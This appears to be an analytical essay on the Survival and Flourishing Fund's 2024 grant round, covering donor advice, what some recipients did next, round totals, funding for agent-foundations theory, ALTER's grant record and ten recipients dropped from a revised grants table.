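Mowshowitz's list is longer and more personal. For each organisation, he gave its focus, its leader, how much money it could use and how confident he was in it. "High" funding need meant that an organisation could probably make good use of more than $2 million. High confidence meant that he knew enough to be sure it was at least a good choice. He stressed that even a low rating was praise, since most applicants had not made his list. The AI Futures Project's application made him want to give his money more than any other application did. He was less sure of some of the Main Track's favourites, with medium confidence in the Centre for Long-Term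 Resilience and low confidence in Longview.

He advised donors to use what they knew personally about people and projects rather than simply copy him, because opportunities that look good to everyone have probably found funding already. He also meant his ratings for outside donors. He thought regranting organisations were clearly the wrong choice for SFF, whose Recommenders were there to evaluate projects themselves, but reasonable for a small donor with no time for research.

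Todd and Mowshowitz had both just served as Recommenders, so where they agree with SFF's table, they add little independent evidence. Advice of this kind also goes out of date quickly. Mowshowitz wrote that METR did not need any money after it had secured major funding elsewhere, but METR had the largest entry in SFF's list after the 2025 round, $1.21 million in a scenario with $15 million more.

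### What some recipients did next

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might surpass human abilities within a few years. It became one of the best-known forecasts in the field. On its fundraising page, the AI Futures Project (2025) reported about a million unique visitors to the scenario's website, coverage in the *New York Times*, and about 35 tabletop exercises in which participants played through the arrival of very powerful AI. It has since published *AI 2040*, which sets out the group's proposals for what should happen instead.

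SFF's money helped to pay for the AI Futures Project, which names SFF and one major individual donor as its main sources of funds. It is less clear that the 2024 round produced the scenario, because the team was already running its exercises when Mowshowitz evaluated the application, and the other donor might have provided the money instead. The project's success brought more support from SFF, which recommended $2.035 million for it in 2025, four times the 2024 amount.

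In 2025, SFF offered Palisade $1.133 million, nearly all as a matching pledge. Palisade Research (2025) reported in December of that year that it had about seven months of funding left, and hoped the match would carry it through 2026 and let it hire two to four research engineers. Grants in the 2026 round added about $1.84 million.

In 2025 the director of the Center for AI Policy, Green-Lowe, appealed for donations and warned that it would shut down without more funding within 30 days. Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that the centre was closing for lack of funds after two years of work. A former employee later blamed several things, including hasty hiring and the high standard that funders set for advocacy groups, and credited SFF with backing the centre more than once. SFF's earlier simulation had suggested limited enthusiasm for the centre, which would have received nothing more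 from an extra $5 million and $90,000 more from an extra $10 million.

The amounts recommended for some organizations changed sharply between 2024 and 2025. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table of grants, the Center for AI Safety's total fell from $1.146 million to $289,000, while the AI Policy Institute's rose from $142,000 to $1.635 million. All three of the Main Track's named Recommenders had left by 2025, which may explain part of the change.

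### The round among its neighbours

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) held two rounds in 2023 and one main round in each year since. The figures below, from its announcements, are amounts it had distributed or expected to distribute.

| Round | Estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $10 million | $21 million |
| Second half of 2023 | $9–21 million | $21.29 million |
| 2024 | $5–15 million | $19.86 million |
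| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.92 million |
| 2026 (main round) | $14–28 million | $63.64 million |

The 2024 round was about the size of one half-year round in 2023. Every round in the table ended above the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) estimate, and the margin has widened since 2024, so applicants have had good reason to think the published ranges are low. For 2025, SFF recommended $34.33 million and counted another $0.59 million in excess Speculation Grants. The outside analyst's total is slightly lower, at $34.23 million. Both totals include matching pledges.

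Survival and Flourishing Fund grants jumped to $63.64 million in 2026 because Moskovitz contributed alongside Tallinn. SFF had announced the round with Tallinn as its Funder, but its grants table also lists Moskovitz for many recipients. Grants under Moskovitz's name total about $29 million. Tallinn's total about $34 million, including matching pledges, which is roughly what he had committed in 2025.

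## Theoretical alignment research and the case of ALTER

Eight of the round's recipients mainly develop theory. Some study agent foundations, which is mathematical and conceptual work on what agents, goals and reasoning are, in the hope of making advanced AI easier to align. Others build theories of what happens inside trained neural networks. Recommendations for the eight totaled $1.10 million, about 6% of the round. The breakdown below comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table.

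| Recipient | Recommended | Main | Freedom | Synthetic Mean | Speculation Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $343,000 | $343,000 | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Topos Institute | $213,000 | $0 | $213,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Alignment Research Center | $197,000 | $142,000 | $16,000 | $38,000 | $50,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Directions | $103,000 | $0 | $103,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Simplex | $74,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $69,000 | $45,000 |
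| Alignment of Complex Systems | $64,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $52,000 | $40,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $54,000 | $0 | $54,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $53,000 | $0 | $53,000 | $0 | $260,000 |

Four of the eight recipients (Topos, Eisenstat, MIRI and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute) got their combined $423,000 entirely from the Freedom Track. None of the eight received money from the Fairness Track.

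### What the eight work on

Sam Eisenstat is a mathematician who previously worked at MIRI. He has studied logical uncertainty, the problem of how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. He has also developed a theory of concepts called condensation, which concerns when two minds that organise the same information efficiently will form matching concepts. Knowing this would help people judge whether they can translate an AI's concepts into their own.

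The Topos Institute, in Berkeley, works on applied category theory. Category theory studies mathematical structures through the maps between them, and Topos uses it to build tools that let people model complicated systems together. SFF's Initiative Committee gave $300,000 in 2024 for one of these tools, CatColab, on top of $100,000 in general support. Topos received more from the committee than from the main round.

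The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute looks for a mathematical basis for metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. It is the furthest of the eight from ordinary AI research.

The Alignment Research Center tries to explain a neural network's behaviour with "heuristic arguments", which are less strict than proofs but still formal enough for a computer to process. Researchers could use them to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action too rare to show up in testing, or to notice when a network produces a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason.

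Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. In a regular statistical model with *d* parameters and *n* data points, the penalty for complexity grows as (*d*/2) log *n*. Neural networks are not regular, because many parameter settings produce the same behaviour, so the theory replaces *d*/2 with λ, the learning coefficient, which is usually much smaller. Researchers estimate λ locally and track it during training to see when a network acquires new internal structure.

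Simplex draws on computational mechanics, a theory of prediction from physics. When a process with hidden states generates a sequence, an ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state and updates it after every symbol. These probabilities form a geometric pattern that researchers can calculate in advance. Simplex's founders identified this pattern in the internal activations of small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

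The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague studies situations with many interacting agents, including cases where a whole, such as a company, and its parts all behave like agents with their own goals.

MIRI is hard to classify because it did more than any other organisation to establish agent foundations but had mostly left the subject by the time of the round. It turned towards policy and public communication at the start of 2024 and parted ways with its agent foundations team that year. Its remaining technical research was largely about governance, such as how countries could verify an agreement to halt AI development. Its $54,000 is better not counted as funding for theoretical research, and without it the total falls to $1.05 million.

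Other definitions of agent foundations are reasonable. A stricter one might class Timaeus and Simplex as interpretability groups, because they run experiments on real networks, and exclude Topos, because much of its work has no direct connection to AI. A broader one might include AGI Inherent Non-Safety, which received $135,000 from the Freedom Track and whose name suggests an argument that nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe. If only Eisenstat counts, which is the narrowest definition, agent foundations received about half a percent of the round.

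### Should a donor in a hurry pay for slow research?

Mowshowitz did not rule out research that would take a long time to produce results, and he specifically still wanted to fund agent foundations. He was uncertain how soon very powerful AI would arrive and which technical path would lead there, and he thought the expected value of another dollar in this area was still very large. But he emphasized it less than he had in 2021.

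He also thinks many of the best grants have payoffs with very long tails, where most achieve little and a few achieve an enormous amount. Abstract mathematics fits that description, and he acknowledged that it is hard to fund on the chance that it changes the world.

His own essay contains the premise for the opposing case. In 2021 he was comfortable holding money back until better opportunities appeared. By 2024 he believed time was short, and that the course of AI regulation and many technical choices would soon be largely set. He concluded that donors should discount the future more steeply and spend faster. He did not direct this at theorists, but they lose the most from a higher discount rate.

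If a research programme needs ten years and a donor thinks there is a 25% chance of having that long, the programme must do four times as much good per dollar when completed to match one that is certain to finish in time. That isn't an absurd requirement if hardly anyone else is paying for the work, and partial results may be useful earlier. But the factor grows quickly as timelines shorten, reaching twenty if the chance is 5%.

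Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the field, had already done a version of this calculation. They had set up MIRI's agent foundations team, but became increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time, which is why MIRI and the team separated. I find this the most serious evidence against funding this work, since neither of them doubted that the questions mattered.

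The round supported a small amount of theoretical work, with the eight groups receiving about 14% of the Freedom Track's money and 4% of the Main Track's. Mowshowitz was one of three people on the Freedom panel, so his views may explain part of the difference between the tracks. His views fit the MIRI grant well. He was confident that MIRI deserved support, but its needs exceeded his whole budget and he thought other donors could easily understand its cause. In such cases he still saw value in a small contribution as an endorsement.

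Speculation Grantors were more generous to theory than the Recommenders were. They had given the eight groups $615,000 before the round ended. The eight were due about $1.31 million, including a $260,000 early grant that the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute kept in full. Early grants made up nearly half of that total, compared with about a quarter across the round. Excluding the institute, the share was about a third.

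A larger budget would have helped some of them. Eisenstat gained $70,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulation of an extra $5 million and $130,000 in its simulation of an extra $10 million. The larger gain would have more than doubled his grant. The Alignment Research Center and Topos appear only in the $10 million simulation, with $110,000 and $70,000 respectively.

### ALTER and the learning-theoretic agenda

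The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) is an Israeli charity directed by David Manheim. According to its end-of-2024 update, AI policy and standards had become its main focus. It worked with the AI safety consortium of NIST, the American standards institute, and on an international standard for human oversight of AI. It also worked on biosecurity and on a bill to put iodine in Israel's table salt, which reached the Knesset that December.

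ALTER is connected to theoretical alignment through Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who leads the learning-theoretic agenda. In 2022, Kosoy was on ALTER's board and advertised a post there for a researcher to join her. A grant from the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme was to pay for the post. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, ALTER agreed to return the roughly two thirds of the grant that it had not yet spent or committed.

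The agenda aims to develop a mathematical theory of learning agents. In her funding appeal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy said that such a theory would let researchers rigorously analyse the threat from unaligned AI and prove that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions. The appeal sought money for a third researcher in her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), and raised nothing.

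Learning theory usually judges an agent by its regret, which is how much less reward it collects than it could have if it had known its environment from the start. A bound on regret guarantees that the agent learns well, but standard bounds often assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers. This is implausible when the agent is a small part of a much more complicated world. Kosoy addresses this problem with infra-Bayesianism. In the theory's simplest form, the agent holds a set of probability distributions and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set. This lets the agent describe the parts of the world it understands without specifying the rest.

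Kosoy has built on this foundation to propose an alignment method called Physicalist Superimitation, which she describes as a hypothesised protocol designed to learn a user's values reliably and act on them. The interview series Guardians of Alignment introduced her as a defender of theory against the experimental approach of the leading AI companies. Its host argued that imprecisely posed questions, such as whether wanting things leads by default to seeking power, become clashes of intuition that nobody can settle.

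In 2024 Kosoy also joined ALTER's staff to work on Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA. ALTER (2025) reported that by mid-2025 her team was a separate organisation that still received some administrative help. ALTER's results in SFF's rounds therefore only partly reflect what evaluators thought of her mathematics.

### Did ALTER get money in 2024?

ALTER says it had hoped SFF would fund the rest of its budget, but it received only "a small speculation grant" early on and was "given nothing in the main round". SFF's current list of recipients does not include ALTER.

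A third-party copy of what appears to be an earlier version of SFF's table does include ALTER, with a $10,000 recommendation and a $40,000 Speculation Grant. The two accounts are compatible, because the Speculation Grant was larger than the recommendation and the round would have added nothing to it.

The feedback was disappointing. ALTER learned that the round was oversubscribed and that one evaluator did not consider Israel a priority country. ALTER thought this was a slight misunderstanding, because its policy work is almost entirely international. Another evaluator said that organisations with several priorities were harder to assess, which is plausible given how little time the Recommenders had. ALTER was left with very little in reserve and expected almost all of its 2025 income to come from contracts with ARIA and the think tank RAND.

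Its full record with the fund, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table of grants, looks erratic:

| Round | Amount listed | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | $400,000 | General support |
| Second half of 2023 | $23,000 | Part of a $339,900 award |
| 2024 | None | Speculation Grant only |
| 2025 | $82,000 | $60,000 plus a $22,000 matching pledge |
| 2026 (main round) | None | |

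The table's 2023 figure of $23,000 is misleading by itself. ALTER described an award of $339,900, with $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants for learning theory and mathematical alignment and the last $23,000 from SFF. The announcement by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) instead attributes the whole sum to Lightspeed, with the $23,000 as a second instalment, and lists $0 from SFF's own process. Tallinn was the largest donor to both programmes, so the two accounts differ mainly on whose evaluators made the decision.

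ALTER's $82,000 in the 2025 entry came entirely from the Freedom Track. ALTER had already received $60,000 of it as a Speculation Grant, so the round added only a conditional $22,000. This is a matching pledge, marked ‡ in the entry, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists at one dollar for each outside dollar, with a deadline of 31 March 2026.

Although ALTER is absent from the 2026 list, it names "SFF Speculation matching grants" among its main sources of support and says it has tentative funding until the end of 2028 (ALTER, 2026).

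### Ten recipients that dropped off the list

ALTER was not the only organisation to disappear between the two versions of the 2024 table. The earlier copy has 89 rows and $19,392,000 in recommendations, and the current one has 80 rows. These are the ten missing recipients, with the figures from the earlier copy:

| Recipient | Recommended | Speculation Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | $252,000 | None listed |
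| AI Commercialization Risks and Disclosures Program | $244,000 | $10,000 |
| Atlas Computing Institute | $184,000 | $795,000 |
| AI Disaster Prevention Lab | $122,000 | $240,000 |
| PIBBSS | $49,000 | $240,000 |
| AI Safety Camp | $12,000 | $30,000 |
| Project on the core drivers of goal-achieving mental activity | $11,000 | $18,000 |
| Niagara University | $11,000 | $12,000 |
| ALTER | $10,000 | $40,000 |
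| CEEALAR | $1,000 | $10,000 |

Their recommendations come to $896,000. Lightcone Infrastructure, at $513,500, is in the current table but not the earlier one. Subtracting $896,000 and adding $513,500 gives $19,009,500, which matches SFF's published $19.01 million.

Other evidence also suggests that the earlier copy is genuine. ALTER confirms its Speculation Grant in an update, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of further opportunities still includes Niagara University, which looks new only because its original $11,000 no longer appears in the main table.

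Neither SFF nor ALTER explains the change. SFF warns generally that some grants might not happen, but does not mention these ten. Eight of them had early grants larger than their recommendations, but that cannot have been the rule for leaving recipients out, because seven others with such grants are still on the list.

The revision affects how theoretical research appears in the round. PIBBSS runs a research fellowship that brings ideas from other sciences to alignment, and the project on goal-achieving mental activity is agent foundations research, though it isn't labelled that way. If all eight organisations kept their early grants, as ALTER did, SFF's total of $19.86 million omits about $1.39 million that was paid out.

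### Theory in the next two rounds

Agent foundations did much better after 2024. The table below gives the Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures for the researchers and groups closest to the subject.

| Recipient | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat | $103,000 | $593,000 | $500,000 |
| Dovetail | – | – | $1,019,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) | – | $244,000 | $203,000 |
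| James Payor | – | $202,000 | $207,000 |
| John Wentworth | – | $258,000 | – |
| David Lorell | – | $230,000 | – |
| CORAL | – | $140,000 | – |
| Total | $103,000 | $1,667,000 | $1,929,000 |

Wentworth and Lorell study natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will summarise the world with many of the same concepts. Payor is known for a lemma in provability logic that helps show when programs that can read each other's code will cooperate. Dovetail is a small research group led by Alex Altair.

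Part of the rise is a recovery from a low point. In 2023, Lightspeed Grants supported individual theorists with grants that included $266,000 for Payor and $100,400 for a project called Jha Agent Foundations Research, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The 2024 main round included no equivalent grants.

The support also became broader in 2025. The Main Track, which had given Eisenstat nothing in 2024, gave him $251,000. It supplied $634,000 of the 2025 total of $1.667 million, almost as much as the Freedom Track. Soares, despite his pessimism about the field, was on the Main panel that year, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's panel totals do not show whether he backed any of this funding.

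In 2026 most of the money came from a different donor, Dustin Moskovitz. SFF's table lists about $1.8 million of the $1.93 million under his name, including $1 million of Dovetail's grant and $435,000 of Eisenstat's, and $130,000 under Tallinn's. The table does not show how the process divided grants between the two men, so the split is weak evidence of what either prefers.

CORAL, Kosoy's group, is not on the 2026 list, but it needed the round's funding less than most groups. ALTER reported that CORAL had support from ARIA, Britain's AI Security Institute and Open Philanthropy until about the end of 2027.
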